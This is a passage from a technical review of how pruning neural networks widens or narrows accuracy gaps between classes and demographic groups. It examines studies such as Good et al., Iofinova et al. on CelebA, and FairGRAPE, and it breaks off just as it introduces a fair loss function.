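Good and colleagues also removed weights at random. The resulting slopes were between −1.40 and −0.76, and their method counts any slope below 1 as a narrowing of gaps. Since random pruning also reduced accuracy the most, they took this as proof that lower accuracy does not by itself raise the slope above 1.

But the gaps did not narrow. When classes are equal in size, the slope is the product of two quantities:

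slope = (correlation between balances before and after) × (spread after / spread before).

With random pruning at a ratio of 2, the squared correlation was only 0.037, so the correlation was about −0.19. A slope of −1.395 then implies that the standard deviation across classes was about seven times as large as before. The appendix roughly confirms this, since the variance rose about 40 times, from 0.0038 before pruning to 0.1504 after. Random pruning therefore made the classes far more unequal, and the slope was low only because a class's position before pruning hardly predicted its position afterwards.

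The slope is much more reliable for magnitude pruning, because the squared correlation was at least 0.87 at every ratio. The variance across classes also fell at light pruning, from 0.0038 to 0.0034 at a ratio of 2. So the gaps narrowed slightly, and reshuffling can't explain the result.

Pruning may not be what narrowed the differences between classes, though. The pruned models had an extra round of fine-tuning that the dense models did not, and their accuracy rose slightly at a ratio of 2. *Sparse but Not Simpler* found that fine-tuning alone can change class accuracies about as much as the further step of pruning to 70% sparsity. Good and colleagues recommend moderate pruning to reduce differences between classes, but fine-tuning the dense models for the same time might work just as well.

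### Smaller networks and harder tasks

At high compression ratios, gaps widened more in small networks than in large ones. At a ratio of 50, the variance between classes rose about ninefold in ResNet-20 but only three and a half times in ResNet-110. The differences between neighbouring sizes were mostly statistically significant at high ratios, except between ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 with magnitude pruning. At low ratios, network size rarely mattered.

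Good and colleagues link wider gaps to less complex models in their abstract but to more complex ones in their conclusion. Their results support the abstract.

One simple explanation is that the same compression ratio leaves a small network with fewer weights than a large one. ResNet-110 has about six times as many weights as ResNet-20, so it still has about six times as many after both lose 98%. Pruning networks of different sizes to the same number of weights would show whether the original size matters in itself.

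Harder datasets also tended to have steeper slopes. On MNIST digits, the slope was clearly above 1 only at a ratio of 50. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it was above 1 from a ratio of 20, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from a ratio of 10. However, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments used LeNet, a much older and smaller network than the ResNet-56 used for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the type of network may explain some of the difference. The cleanest evidence that difficulty matters is that the slope was significantly steeper for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10 at ratios of 20 and 50. Even this comparison doesn't isolate difficulty completely, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class.

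### Undecayed Pruning

Most networks train with weight decay, which adds a penalty of ½ε × (sum of squared weights) to the loss, where ε is a small constant. Gradient-based pruning scores a weight θ by |θ × g|, where g is the slope of this total loss with respect to θ. At the end of training, the penalty's slope may exactly cancel the slope of the classification loss for a useful weight. Both g and the score are then zero, so the weight looks useless.

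Undecayed Pruning, the method that Good and colleagues propose, takes the penalty out of the slope:

score = |−θ × g + ε × θ²|.

Suppose ε is 0.0005, as in their ResNet experiments. One weight is 0.5 with a total slope of zero, and another is 0.1 with a total slope of 0.0002. Gradient-based pruning scores them 0 and 0.00002 and removes the larger weight. Undecayed Pruning scores them 0.000125 and 0.000015 and removes the smaller one. If every total slope is zero, the score becomes ε × θ², which ranks the weights exactly as magnitude pruning does and offers one reason why that crude method works so well.

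On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, Undecayed Pruning had lower slopes than magnitude pruning at every ratio. At ratios of 20 and 50, its slopes were 1.160 and 1.553, compared with 1.239 and 1.791 for magnitude pruning. It also kept more accuracy, so its slopes may be lower because it affects classes more evenly or because it does less damage overall.

### Comparing methods at the same loss of accuracy

The next table ranks several methods by how much accuracy ResNet-56 loses on CIFAR-10 when pruned with each. As before, the last column is calculated from the published averages and shows how much the gaps grow, in percentage points. The filter-pruning method CHIP removes channels whose output largely duplicates that of other channels. The lottery-ticket method removes weights in small steps and resets the remaining weights to their starting values after each step.

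| Method | Compression ratio | Accuracy lost | Gaps multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecayed | 20 | 2.4 points | 1.13 |
| Lottery ticket | 22.74 | 2.9 points | 1.09 |
| Magnitude | 20 | 3.5 points | 1.19 |
| Gradient | 20 | 4.4 points | 1.30 |
| CHIP (filters) | 19.11 | 6.2 points | 1.39 |
| Undecayed | 50 | 7.5 points | 1.42 |
| Magnitude | 50 | 10.6 points | 1.58 |
| Gradient | 50 | 11.1 points | 1.68 |
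| Lottery ticket | 55.51 | 11.6 points | 1.33 |

Except with the lottery-ticket method, the more a pruning method reduces accuracy, the more the gaps grow. Undecayed Pruning and magnitude pruning seem to follow the same relationship between accuracy loss and gap growth. Undecayed Pruning's advantage therefore appears to come from preserving accuracy, with no sign that it spreads a given loss more evenly across subgroups.

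The same goes for filter pruning. At a ratio of about 20, CHIP widened gaps more than magnitude pruning did, but it also lost nearly twice as much accuracy. Magnitude pruning would widen them about as much at a similar loss. This comparison is tentative because CHIP had only 15 models and probably a different fine-tuning schedule. At a ratio of 1.75, its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.4% and its slope was 0.516. Removing filters is unlikely to add almost five points, so most of that improvement probably came from further training.

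The lottery-ticket method seems to widen accuracy gaps less than magnitude pruning does. At the highest pruning ratio shown, it widened them by 33% instead of 58%, though it lost slightly more accuracy. The lottery-ticket results came from only 10 models, which had 85.5% accuracy before pruning, so part of the difference may come from the training.

How a method divides pruning between layers may also matter. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traces most of the uneven damage in small network-intrusion detectors to a recipe that prunes layer by layer, and describes this cause as removable. The detectors classify tabular data, and the paper does not dispute the findings on images. Large image networks have thousands of weights in their first layer, and the standard software for gradual pruning does not prune that layer. Still, experiments that prune every layer equally may overstate how much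 inequality comes from lost capacity.

### Filter pruning when some classes are small

Blakeney, Huish and colleagues (2021), in *Simon Says*, studied filter pruning and class size together. They cut 15 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes to 50%, 20% or 10% of their training images, trained a ResNet on the result, and removed 45% of the filters in each layer. They also tried knowledge distillation, in which the pruned network is trained to imitate the dense one as well as to predict the labels. The table averages their results over the five classes in each band. The last column shows their strongest combined distillation method, which trains the pruned network to match both the dense network's outputs and where in the image its internal layers respond most.

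| Training images kept | Pruned, full dataset | Pruned, reduced dataset | Pruned with distillation, reduced dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.9% | 76.9% | 82.0% |
| 20% | 86.9% | 72.3% | 82.4% |
| 10% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

Smaller classes had lower accuracy. The worst case was shrews, whose accuracy fell from 76.5% to 30.0%. But the first two columns both describe pruned networks. A dense network would also do worse on a class with a tenth of the images, so without its results we cannot tell how much of the drop pruning caused.

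Distillation greatly helped the small classes and barely changed overall accuracy, which was 77.1% with it and 77.2% without. This counts against the idea that the loss of overall accuracy determines how unequal the classes become. But if the published figures all describe the same models, the 85 untouched classes must have lost about 2.6 points each on average. It is unclear whether the dense network was trained on the full dataset or the reduced one. If it was the full one, distillation passed on information from the missing images, which an engineer whose class was small to begin with wouldn't have.

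Blakeney and colleagues propose two measures that need only one dense and one pruned model. Both start from the percentage change in each class's false positive and false negative rates. Combined Error Variance is the average squared distance of the classes from the average change. Symmetric Distance Error is the average over classes of

|change in false negative rate − change in false positive rate| / √2.

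If a class's false negative and false positive rates both rise by 50%, the class adds nothing to this second measure. If its false negative rate rises by 50% and its false positive rate falls by 20%, it adds 70/√2, or about 49, because the network now predicts the class too rarely. On the reduced dataset, distillation cut the first measure from 4,237 to 852 and the second from 51 to 25.

Like the relative increases in the CelebA study, these measures have the weakness of treating a rise in the false negative rate from 2% to 4% the same as a rise from 30% to 60%. Blakeney and colleagues also found that pruned networks had a lower Combined Error Variance when their internal layers stayed closer to the dense network's, and they offer this as an explanation for the bias. The explanation is partly circular, because Combined Error Variance is itself based on how far the pruned network's errors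 differ from the dense network's.

Distillation can also change the accuracy of individual classes by itself. *What's Left After Distillation?* (2025) reports statistically significant changes in as many as 41% of classes, even on balanced datasets. Training a pruned network to imitate a dense one may reduce the harm from pruning, but it doesn't guarantee that every class keeps its accuracy.

### Vision transformers

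The results for convolutional networks carry over at least partly to transformers. *Sparse but Not Simpler* tested DeiT-III, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. It used Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its inputs. Removing 70% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points compared with a dense model given the same fine-tuning, while removing 90% lowered it by about 20 points.

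At 90% sparsity, the differences in accuracy loss between classes were mostly real. The researchers split each class's 50 test images into halves and compared the losses in the two, which gave a reliability of 0.70, where 1 would mean no noise. At 70% sparsity the reliability was only 0.49. Wanda and magnitude pruning harmed largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 90% sparsity. As with the convolutional networks, the pruning method seems to matter less than the number of weights removed. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so small classes can't be the main explanation here either.

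In a further experiment with the models from *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruning 70% of the weights without fine-tuning lowered accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the removed weights in the part of the dense network that this class depends on brought accuracy back to 92%. Across 100 classes, the same repair reversed 93% of the drop that Wanda pruning caused in the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Restoring an equal number of weights in other classes' parts or in random parts reversed at most 42%. Pruning seems to hurt a class mainly by removing specific weights that the class needs, whether or not the class is rare.

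*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) concerns people rather than object classes, but it removes a few chosen components instead of compressing the network. It examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of people in 42 professions. Removing four attention heads lowered a measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly raised accuracy. Removing random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. The results for age were weaker and less consistent.

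In *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) prune a vision transformer and a convolutional network to make diagnoses depend less on skin colour. They measure how each filter or attention head responds across an image, and keep those that respond strongly in one small area, which suggests a response to the lesion. They remove those that respond moderately over most of the image, which suggests a response to the surrounding skin. Choosing what to remove requires no skin-tone labels, and they report less bias and a smaller model. But the rule depends on the lesion filling only a small part of the picture, because a filter that responds to a large lesion could look like one that responds to skin.

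## CelebA again: heavy pruning with little added bias

In the experiments on object classes, gaps mostly grew when pruning reduced overall accuracy. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, a 2023 paper by Eugenia Iofinova, Alexandra Peste and Dan Alistarh, examines CelebA networks that lost no overall accuracy, even with 99% of their weights removed. Pruning up to about 90% or 95% sparsity exaggerated the links between facial attributes and gender or age only a little, but pruning beyond that clearly exaggerated them more.

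### Forty attributes at once, or one at a time

The main network was a ResNet-18 with 40 outputs, each giving the probability that one of the 40 CelebA attributes is present. The outputs share the same internal features. The researchers also trained separate networks for seven of the attributes, including "Blond Hair", "Oval Face" and "Big Nose". They used gradual magnitude pruning with a global threshold, at six sparsity levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

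The 40-attribute networks trained for 100 passes through the training images. Pruning began at the tenth pass, and the last 20 passes were for fine-tuning. The single-attribute networks trained for 20 passes, and the last four were for fine-tuning.

Accuracy averaged over the 40 attributes was 90.4% for the dense networks, 91.5% at 99% sparsity and 91.1% at 99.5%. The sparse networks may have scored higher partly because the dense ones began to overfit after about 40 passes through the training data. The researchers kept the version with the best validation score, but it was still overconfident.

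They also report AUC, which normally measures how well a model ranks images, regardless of the threshold for a "yes". Their AUC values seem to be balanced accuracy instead, the average of the recall for people with an attribute and the recall for people without it. For "Smiling", AUC and accuracy are both 92.3%. A classifier that accurate would normally have a much higher AUC, but its balanced accuracy would be close to its accuracy because about half the faces are smiling. If so, balanced accuracy fell from 80.5% for the dense networks to 79.7% at 99.5% sparsity, so the most heavily pruned networks were worse at recognising the rarer value of an attribute despite their higher overall accuracy.

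### Bias amplification

Iofinova and colleagues mainly measure bias amplification. For an attribute that is more common in a group, such as women, it is

bias amplification = (group's share of people predicted to have the attribute) − (group's share of people who really have it).

If the attribute is less common in the group, the formula uses the share of people outside the group instead, so a positive value always means the predictions exaggerate the link. The groups come from four CelebA labels: "Male", "Young", "Chubby" and "Pale Skin". The researchers left out attribute-group pairs with no significant link, and pairs where some combination was very rare.

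Suppose 200 people in a test set have wavy hair, and 120 of them (60%) are women. A model predicts wavy hair for 150 people, of whom 105 (70%) are women. Bias amplification is 70% − 60% = 10 percentage points.

A model can make many errors without amplifying bias. If it finds only half of the wavy-haired women and half of the wavy-haired men, with no false positives, women are still 60% of the people it picks out, so bias amplification is zero. The measure counts correct and incorrect "yes" predictions alike, so it can show whether predictions exaggerate a link with gender, but not how much accuracy women or men lost. The paper doesn't give separate accuracies for the groups, so its results can't be converted into excess accuracy gaps.

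### Bias at each level of sparsity

The table shows averages for the 40-attribute networks. Bias amplification is in percentage points, and a prediction counts as uncertain if its probability is between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Sparsity | Accuracy | Bias amplification, gender | Bias amplification, age | Uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 1.7 | 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 17.2% |
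| 90% | 91.0% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 95% | 91.3% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 20.7% |
| 98% | 91.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 | 23.7% |
| 99% | 91.5% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 25.6% |
| 99.5% | 91.1% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 27.6% |

At 95% sparsity, gender bias amplification was only 0.7 points higher than in the dense networks, though that is a relative increase of about 40%. By 99.5% sparsity, it had more than doubled. The averages for "Chubby" and "Pale Skin" stayed below 1 point throughout.

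The averages combine attributes with very different results. Gender bias amplification for "Oval Face" rose from 4.2 points in the dense networks to 6.3 at 95% sparsity and 17.0 at 99.5%. For "Big Nose" it rose from 3.3 to 5.4 and then 12.1 at the same sparsities. It hardly changed for "Smiling" or "Eyeglasses", which are much easier to judge from a photograph.

Negative values also lower the age average. For "Wearing Necklace", age bias amplification went from −2.2 points to −34.4 at 99.5% sparsity, meaning the predictions badly distorted the link with age in the opposite direction. Without this attribute, the average would rise from about 0.7 to 2.5 points instead of from 0.6 to 1.5.

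The necklace result arose because the standard CelebA images are cropped at the neck, so the networks often had to guess about necklaces that the human annotators could see. With uncropped images, the necklace figures at 98% sparsity and above were between −5.8 and −3.4 points, and amplification for neckties at 99.5% sparsity fell from 8.7 points to 3.1. Some of the apparent effect of pruning on bias therefore came from missing information in the images.

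Before pruning, networks trained on a single attribute were more biased than networks trained on 40. Gender bias amplification for "Oval Face" was about 0.15 in the single-attribute network and 0.04 in the 40-attribute one, and for "Big Nose" it was 0.11 and 0.03. Pruning barely changed the single-attribute figures. At very high sparsity the two kinds of network had about the same bias, so heavy pruning removed the advantage of learning many attributes together.

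This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attributes, because the 40-attribute networks also trained for five times as long. Among the single-attribute networks, the dense and pruned ones used different learning-rate schedules, which could hide or exaggerate a small effect of pruning. The researchers suggest switching to single-attribute networks at high sparsity, but their results show roughly equal bias in both kinds of network at that sparsity, and using a separate network for every attribute would undo much of the reduction in size from pruning.

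### Uncertain predictions and entangled features

The share of uncertain predictions in the 40-attribute networks was roughly twice as high at 99.5% sparsity as in the dense networks. The sparse networks also predicted the rarer value of each attribute less often. On average, the number of such predictions fell from 90% to 81% of the number of images that had the rarer value. For "Oval Face", it fell from 84% to about 52%.

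Uncertainty can cause both underprediction and bias amplification. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 women and 200 of the 1,000 men in a test set have an attribute. A dense network recognises it perfectly, so women make up two thirds of its "yes" predictions. A pruned network detects only a weak clue, present in two thirds of people with the attribute and one third of people without it.

Among the women, 267 with the attribute and 200 without it show the clue, so a woman who shows it has a 57% chance of having the attribute. Among the men, 133 with the attribute and 267 without it show the clue, so the chance is 33%. If the network can also recognise gender, and it predicts the attribute when the probability is above 50%, it will predict it for 467 women and no men, although 600 people have it. Women make up 67% of the people with the attribute and 100% of the positive predictions, so bias amplification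 is 33 points even though every probability is correct.

The pruned networks' probabilities were more accurate than the dense networks'. Iofinova and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bands by probability and compared each band's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The average difference, called the expected calibration error, fell from 0.054 in the dense networks to 0.013 at 99.5% sparsity. Some of the added uncertainty may therefore correct the dense networks' overconfidence.

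Later work also found that pruning need not harm calibration. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024), Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein removed up to 70% of the weights from image classifiers and found lower calibration error than in the dense networks at every level. With filter pruning, the error was similar or lower up to about 50% and rose only slightly after that. They did not compare demographic groups, and as the example shows, good calibration doesn't rule out bias amplification. (In language models, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) instead links stronger stereotyping to pruned models choosing "unknown" less often.)

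The other part of the proposed explanation is that a heavily pruned network has less room for separate features, so its predictions for different attributes become entangled. The researchers measured this by using linear regression to predict the network's output for each attribute from its outputs for the other 39. The average R², the share of variation that the regression explains, rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

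This evidence is weaker because the rise is small and the paper gives no R² for the true labels, many of which are related anyway. Someone with a goatee isn't labelled "No Beard", for example. The single-attribute networks also had high bias amplification without having to share features among 40 attributes. When the researchers trained networks to predict one attribute together with either gender or age, bias amplification was close to that of the single-attribute networks. Learning many facial features may lead a network to use more detailed evidence, but adding gender or age as a second task apparently isn't enough.

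Uncertainty doesn't fully predict how an attribute's bias will change. For "Big Lips", the share of uncertain predictions rose from 29.5% to 74.8%, but gender bias amplification fell from +2.4 points to −5.5. Bias in the dense networks explained about 73% of the variation in bias at the highest sparsity levels, so a dense network can help identify attributes to watch. But predicting the final level of bias is easier than predicting how much pruning adds. "Wavy Hair" and "Oval Face" began with similar gender bias amplification, at 4.7 and 4.2 points, but pruning raised the first by 1.9 points and the second by 12.8.

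Some of the labels are also unreliable. The researchers looked at random photographs and found that "Pointy Nose" was often hard to judge. Lipstick was hard to see from the mouth alone, so annotators may have relied on gender or other makeup. If they relied on gender, the true labels contain the bias that the measure is meant to detect.

### Adding a misleading cue on purpose

In real photographs, it is hard to know which features a network uses as a substitute for an attribute. The researchers therefore added an artificial cue, either turning images grey or inserting a small yellow square. For "Blond Hair" and "Smiling", they altered 95% of the training images with the attribute and 5% of those without it. For "Oval Face" and "Big Nose", they altered 65% and 35%, to stop networks from simply memorising the cue on these harder tasks. In the test set, the cue was equally common in images with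 and without the attribute.

The experiment treats images with the cue as the "group". For example, if 80% of the images that a network labels as smiling have the yellow square, but only 50% of the images of smiling faces do, bias amplification is 30 points. The cue raised bias amplification sharply in both dense and pruned networks. Pruning raised it a little further for some attributes, including "Big Nose" and "Smiling".

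This suggests that a network can learn a misleading cue with or without pruning. But the test used only single-attribute networks, where pruning had little effect on bias amplification. It doesn't show how a misleading cue would affect the 40-attribute networks, where heavy pruning did add bias.

De Moura Matos and colleagues also found no sign that removing the smallest filters (magnitude pruning) stops a network from relying on a misleading cue. They trained a network on digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, then tested it on images without that link. Magnitude pruning never raised accuracy above the dense network's 88.9%, while their learned choice of filters raised it to 96.1%. Neither method included fine-tuning in this comparison.

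### Other networks and datasets

ResNet-50 gave very similar results on CelebA with three random seeds. MobileNetV1, a smaller network designed for phones, showed the same trends but deteriorated at lower sparsity. At 99% sparsity its accuracy fell and its bias amplification rose substantially, and at 99.5% it performed so badly that the researchers left it out of the analysis. Pruning a trained dense network instead of pruning during the first training run made little difference.

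The researchers also tried patterns that keep two of every four weights, one of every four, or one of every eight. Gender bias amplification rose slightly with the last two, at sparsities of 75% and 87.5%. The other three categories showed little or no increase with any of the patterns.

They found no significant increase in bias amplification on Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 species with labels such as "furry". This is weak evidence about people because the labels describe whole species rather than individual photographs, so a network can get them right by recognising the species.

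iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, provides a better test of what happens to small classes. It has 182 kinds of animal, some with fewer than 10 training images and some with more than 1,000. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of a class's predictions that are correct, and gave every class equal weight. Average F1 was 50.1% for both the dense networks and those at 90% sparsity, then fell to 48.2% at 95% and 43.7% at 98%.

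On photographs from cameras also used in training, scores fell substantially for classes with 6 to 50 test images but hardly changed for larger classes. The very smallest classes already had extremely low scores. On photographs from other cameras, scores fell for larger classes too, though by less than for smaller ones. So the study that found little added bias on CelebA also found that heavy pruning can hurt rare classes most when overall performance starts to fall.

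### Why the results differ from those of 2020

Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered overall accuracy in the CelebA hair-colour experiment by Hooker and colleagues, but in the 2023 study it slightly raised the 40-attribute networks' accuracy on blond hair. If the reported AUC is balanced accuracy, we can estimate the error rates from the published figures and the test-set counts in the earlier section.

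| Blond hair, dense to 95% sparsity | 2020 | 2023, 40-attribute network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% to 93.4% | 95.6% to 96.1% |
| False negative rate | 22.0% to 29.6% | about 18% to 16% |
| False positive rate | 2.7% to 3.1% | about 2.3% to 2.0% |
| Women's share of people called blond | 94.6% to 93.3% | 95.6% to 96.0% |

The estimated rates give an accuracy close to the published one, which supports the assumption about AUC. Removing 95% of the weights therefore does not have to cause the large rise in missed blond people reported in 2020.

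Iofinova and colleagues credit their higher accuracy to global pruning and a better training schedule. With layer-by-layer pruning to 95% sparsity, an early layer of ResNet-18 with about 37,000 weights keeps only about 1,800, while one of the largest layers, with 2.4 million, keeps about 118,000. A global threshold can remove more weights from the large layer and leave the small one mostly intact.

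The schedule also gave the networks longer to recover. The 2020 networks trained for about 16 passes, with fewer than two after pruning ended. The 40-attribute networks trained for 100 passes, including 20 after pruning. The single-attribute networks trained for 20 passes, not much longer than the 2020 networks, but had four passes after pruning. No experiment changed only the schedule or only the pruning threshold, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Learning 40 attributes together may also have helped.

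The two studies measured different things, so a better recipe doesn't explain their whole disagreement. The 2020 study is known for finding that pruning worsens bias, but by the 2023 measure, pruning reduced bias amplification in its experiment from about 1.4 points to 0.1. In the 40-attribute networks, from the study that found little added bias, bias amplification rose from 2.4 points to 2.8. However, the 2020 study's pruned networks missed many more blond people, both women and men.

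The 2023 figures also don't rule out that pruning reduced accuracy for blond men. The number of men the networks classified as blond, correctly or not, fell from about 113 in the dense networks to 102 at 95% sparsity and 80 at 99.5%. The test set has 180 blond men, so the most heavily pruned networks missed at least 100 of them on average, a false negative rate of at least 55%. The estimated rate for all blond people at that sparsity was only about 18%. The paper doesn't give the dense networks' error rate for blond men, so it's unknown how much of their high false negative rate was caused by pruning.

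The 2023 results don't refute the 2020 results, but show that a good training recipe can prevent the loss of overall accuracy and keep average bias amplification low at sparsities where the earlier networks made many more errors. Determining whether the recipe also protects every subgroup's accuracy would require separate error rates for each group.

### Resetting the decision thresholds

Heavily pruned networks don't predict the rarer value of an attribute often enough, so one remedy is to change the probability threshold for predicting "yes". Iofinova and colleagues chose a new threshold for each attribute so that the number of positive predictions matched the number of actual positives in the validation set. They applied each threshold to everyone, so the method needs attribute labels but no gender or age labels.

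Suppose 200 of 1,000 validation images show an attribute but a network predicts it for only 150. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.42 might add the 50 missing positive predictions. If the network gives lower probabilities to men with the attribute, more of them may be above the new threshold.

This change reduced bias amplification at every sparsity level and almost eliminated it up to 90% sparsity, but it can reduce accuracy. If the probabilities are correct, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest expected errors, so moving it to make the totals match adds errors. Matching the totals also doesn't guarantee that the network labels the right people or that error rates become equal across groups.

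### Overriding the least certain predictions

The researchers also tested replacing the predictions that a dense network was least certain about, those with a probability closest to 0.5. They did this only for attributes where the dense network already had positive bias amplification. They replaced each prediction with either the correct label, which stood in for a human decision, or the dense network's own prediction.

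At 99.5% sparsity, correcting the least certain 5% of predictions lowered mean gender bias amplification by 23%, and correcting 10% lowered it by 35%. These reductions would bring the 4.0-point average in the table above down to about 3.1 and 2.6 points, still more than the dense networks' 1.7. Using the dense network's predictions also helped at 99% sparsity and above, but it helped less at lower sparsity, where the pruned networks had added little bias.

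The human version of the test favors the method, because it replaces some of the network's predictions with correct labels on the same test images used to measure bias. In practice, a person would have to review new photographs as they came in, and might be unsure about the same faces the network tends to get wrong. The person might also have to review far more than 5% of the photographs, because the network predicts 40 attributes for each one, and the least certain 5% of predictions for each attribute could fall on different photographs. Getting replacement labels from the dense network would mean running the large model that pruning was supposed to replace, unless engineers could store its predictions in advance.

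Still, choosing images by uncertainty takes much less computation than the audit proposed in 2020, which needs dozens of trained networks. The 2023 study found that the dense networks were already uncertain about most images whose most common label changed after pruning, so a single dense network can produce a rough list for review. The finding also fits the earlier point that many such changes may be due to chance, which is even more likely with only five networks in each set.

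When a network's uncertainty determines which images a person checks, pruning can also change which images are selected. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, set a confidence threshold that sent roughly the least certain 10% of a dense network's predictions to human review, then used the same threshold for pruned networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pruned to 80% sparsity lost only 0.14 points of accuracy, but 8.5% of the images switched between automatic acceptance and review. Across the networks with similarly small accuracy losses, including ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, roughly 7% to 10% of images switched.

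Kim also proves that two networks can give every image the same label and still differ on any proportion of these review decisions. The label depends only on which class has the highest probability, while the decision to review depends on how high that probability is.

Pruning may not be the main cause of the switches. Networks with weights removed at random from each layer had almost the same rate, 8.6%, and Kim doesn't attribute the changes to sparsity alone. Separately trained dense networks might also disagree about which images need review. Kim's experiments didn't compare demographic groups, so they don't show whether pruning would send some people's photographs to review more often or let more errors about them pass without review.

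## Choosing which weights to remove by their effect on each group

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which weights to remove by their size or by their effect on the whole dataset. Another option is to estimate how much each group depends on each weight and use those estimates to choose. Some researchers have done this to stop pruning from widening accuracy gaps, and others to narrow a gap that the dense model already had.

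### Four weights and two groups

Suppose a score estimates how much the average loss would rise if pruning removed a given weight. The score over all images averages the group scores in proportion to each group's share of the images, so a group with 90% of the images counts nine times as much as a group with 10%. In this invented example, pruning must remove two of the four weights.

| Weight | Importance to group A (90%) | Importance to group B (10%) | Importance over all images |
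|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Ordinary pruning keeps weights 1 and 2. Group A retains 17 of its 20 points of importance (85%), but group B retains only 2 of its 10 (20%). Pruning removes weight 4 first, although it is the weight most important to group B.

Keeping weights 1 and 4 would leave group A with 55% of its importance and group B with 70%. But over all images, this keeps only 10.6 of the 19 points, while ordinary pruning keeps 15.5. Protecting the small group will therefore probably reduce overall accuracy somewhat.

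### FairGRAPE

A method by Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, tries to make every group lose about the same amount of accuracy. For a weight w and a group k, it uses the score

importance of w to k = (g × w)²,

where g is the slope of group k's loss with respect to w. Squaring discards the sign, so a weight whose removal would help a group looks as important as one whose removal would hurt it.

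A group's share of importance is its total importance divided by the total for all groups. FairGRAPE tries to preserve these shares within each layer:

1. Start with no weights, and treat all the groups' shares as equal.
2. Compare each group's current share with its share before pruning, and find the group with the largest relative shortfall.
3. Keep the remaining weight that is most important to that group.
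4. Recalculate the shares and go back to step 2 until the layer has enough weights, then set the others to zero.

In the example, each group's target is its share before pruning, which is 20 out of 30, or 67%, for group A and 33% for group B. Both groups start at 50%, so group A is below its target and the first choice is weight 1. Group B then has 1 out of 11, or 9%, which is below its target, so the next choice is weight 4.

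In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues removed 10% of the remaining weights in each round and then retrained the network for five passes through the data. Removing 99% of the weights this way takes 44 rounds. They used ResNet-34 and the smaller MobileNet-V2, and averaged the results of three runs. Their data came from FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and 10,215 ImageNet photographs of people. They left out UTKFace's "Others" category, which lost the most accuracy in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

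The table shows how well ResNet-34 predicted race on FairFace at 99% sparsity. SNIP, a standard method, uses a similar gradient-based score but calculates it once, from a single batch of images, without regard to group.

| Method | Overall | White | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | Best minus worst of seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 72.0% | 73.9% | 59.6% | 66.2% | 23.6 points |
| Magnitude | 47.9% | 64.7% | 8.6% | 30.0% | 69.7 points |
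| SNIP | 62.3% | 74.1% | 44.5% | 34.8% | 46.0 points |
| FairGRAPE | 65.1% | 72.2% | 47.5% | 48.6% | 32.8 points |

FairGRAPE's gap is smaller than SNIP's mainly because it preserved much more accuracy on Middle Eastern faces, while its accuracy on White faces was slightly lower. The excess accuracy gap for Middle Eastern faces was +10.7 points with FairGRAPE and +21.7 with SNIP. FairGRAPE's gap is still wider than the dense model's.

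In this test, the networks predicted race, and their accuracy was also compared across race groups. When the networks predicted gender instead, FairGRAPE had almost no advantage over SNIP. Overall accuracy was 90.5% with FairGRAPE and 90.4% with SNIP, and the gap between the most and least accurately classified race groups was 7.4 points with both, up from 5.8 in the dense model. On CelebA's facial attributes at 90% sparsity, the gender gap rose from 0.1 points to 0.3 with FairGRAPE, 0.4 with SNIP and 0.7 with magnitude pruning. On the ImageNet photographs at 50% sparsity, FairGRAPE and magnitude pruning gave nearly the same gap.

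It is also unclear how much of FairGRAPE's benefit comes from scoring weights by group. On CelebA, it reached 90.9% accuracy when it removed weights gradually but only 89.3% when it removed them all at once. Lin and colleagues do not report the most informative comparison, which would be gradual pruning with the same score calculated without groups.

Another test replaced the race labels with seven automatically generated clusters of similar images. The standard deviation of the race groups' accuracy losses was 7.4 points with the clusters, 6.1 with the race labels and 10.7 with SNIP. Most of the advantage over SNIP therefore didn't depend on knowing anyone's race. This is useful to engineers without demographic labels, but it may mean that gradual pruning accounts for much of the improvement.

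Choosing different images for an ordinary score did not help. When Lin and colleagues calculated SNIP's scores on UTKFace without any White faces, the standard deviation of the losses rose from 1.6 points to 1.9. Accuracy on Asian faces fell from 85.4% to 83.9%, even though they made up a larger share of the images used for scoring. Lin and colleagues conclude that rebalancing the data can't solve the problem, but their test removed the largest group entirely rather than balancing the groups.

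FairGRAPE removes individual weights, so even at 99% sparsity the network may not run faster on ordinary hardware. Paxton and colleagues point out that the FairGRAPE paper gives no evidence that the method reduces computation. FairGRAPE also did poorly in a later comparison by Hashemizadeh and colleagues, covered in the next section.

### A loss function that favours difficult images

Instead of a new pruning method, Meyer and Wong (2022), in *A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning*, propose a loss function that works with existing ones. It gives more weight to images that the dense model found difficult:

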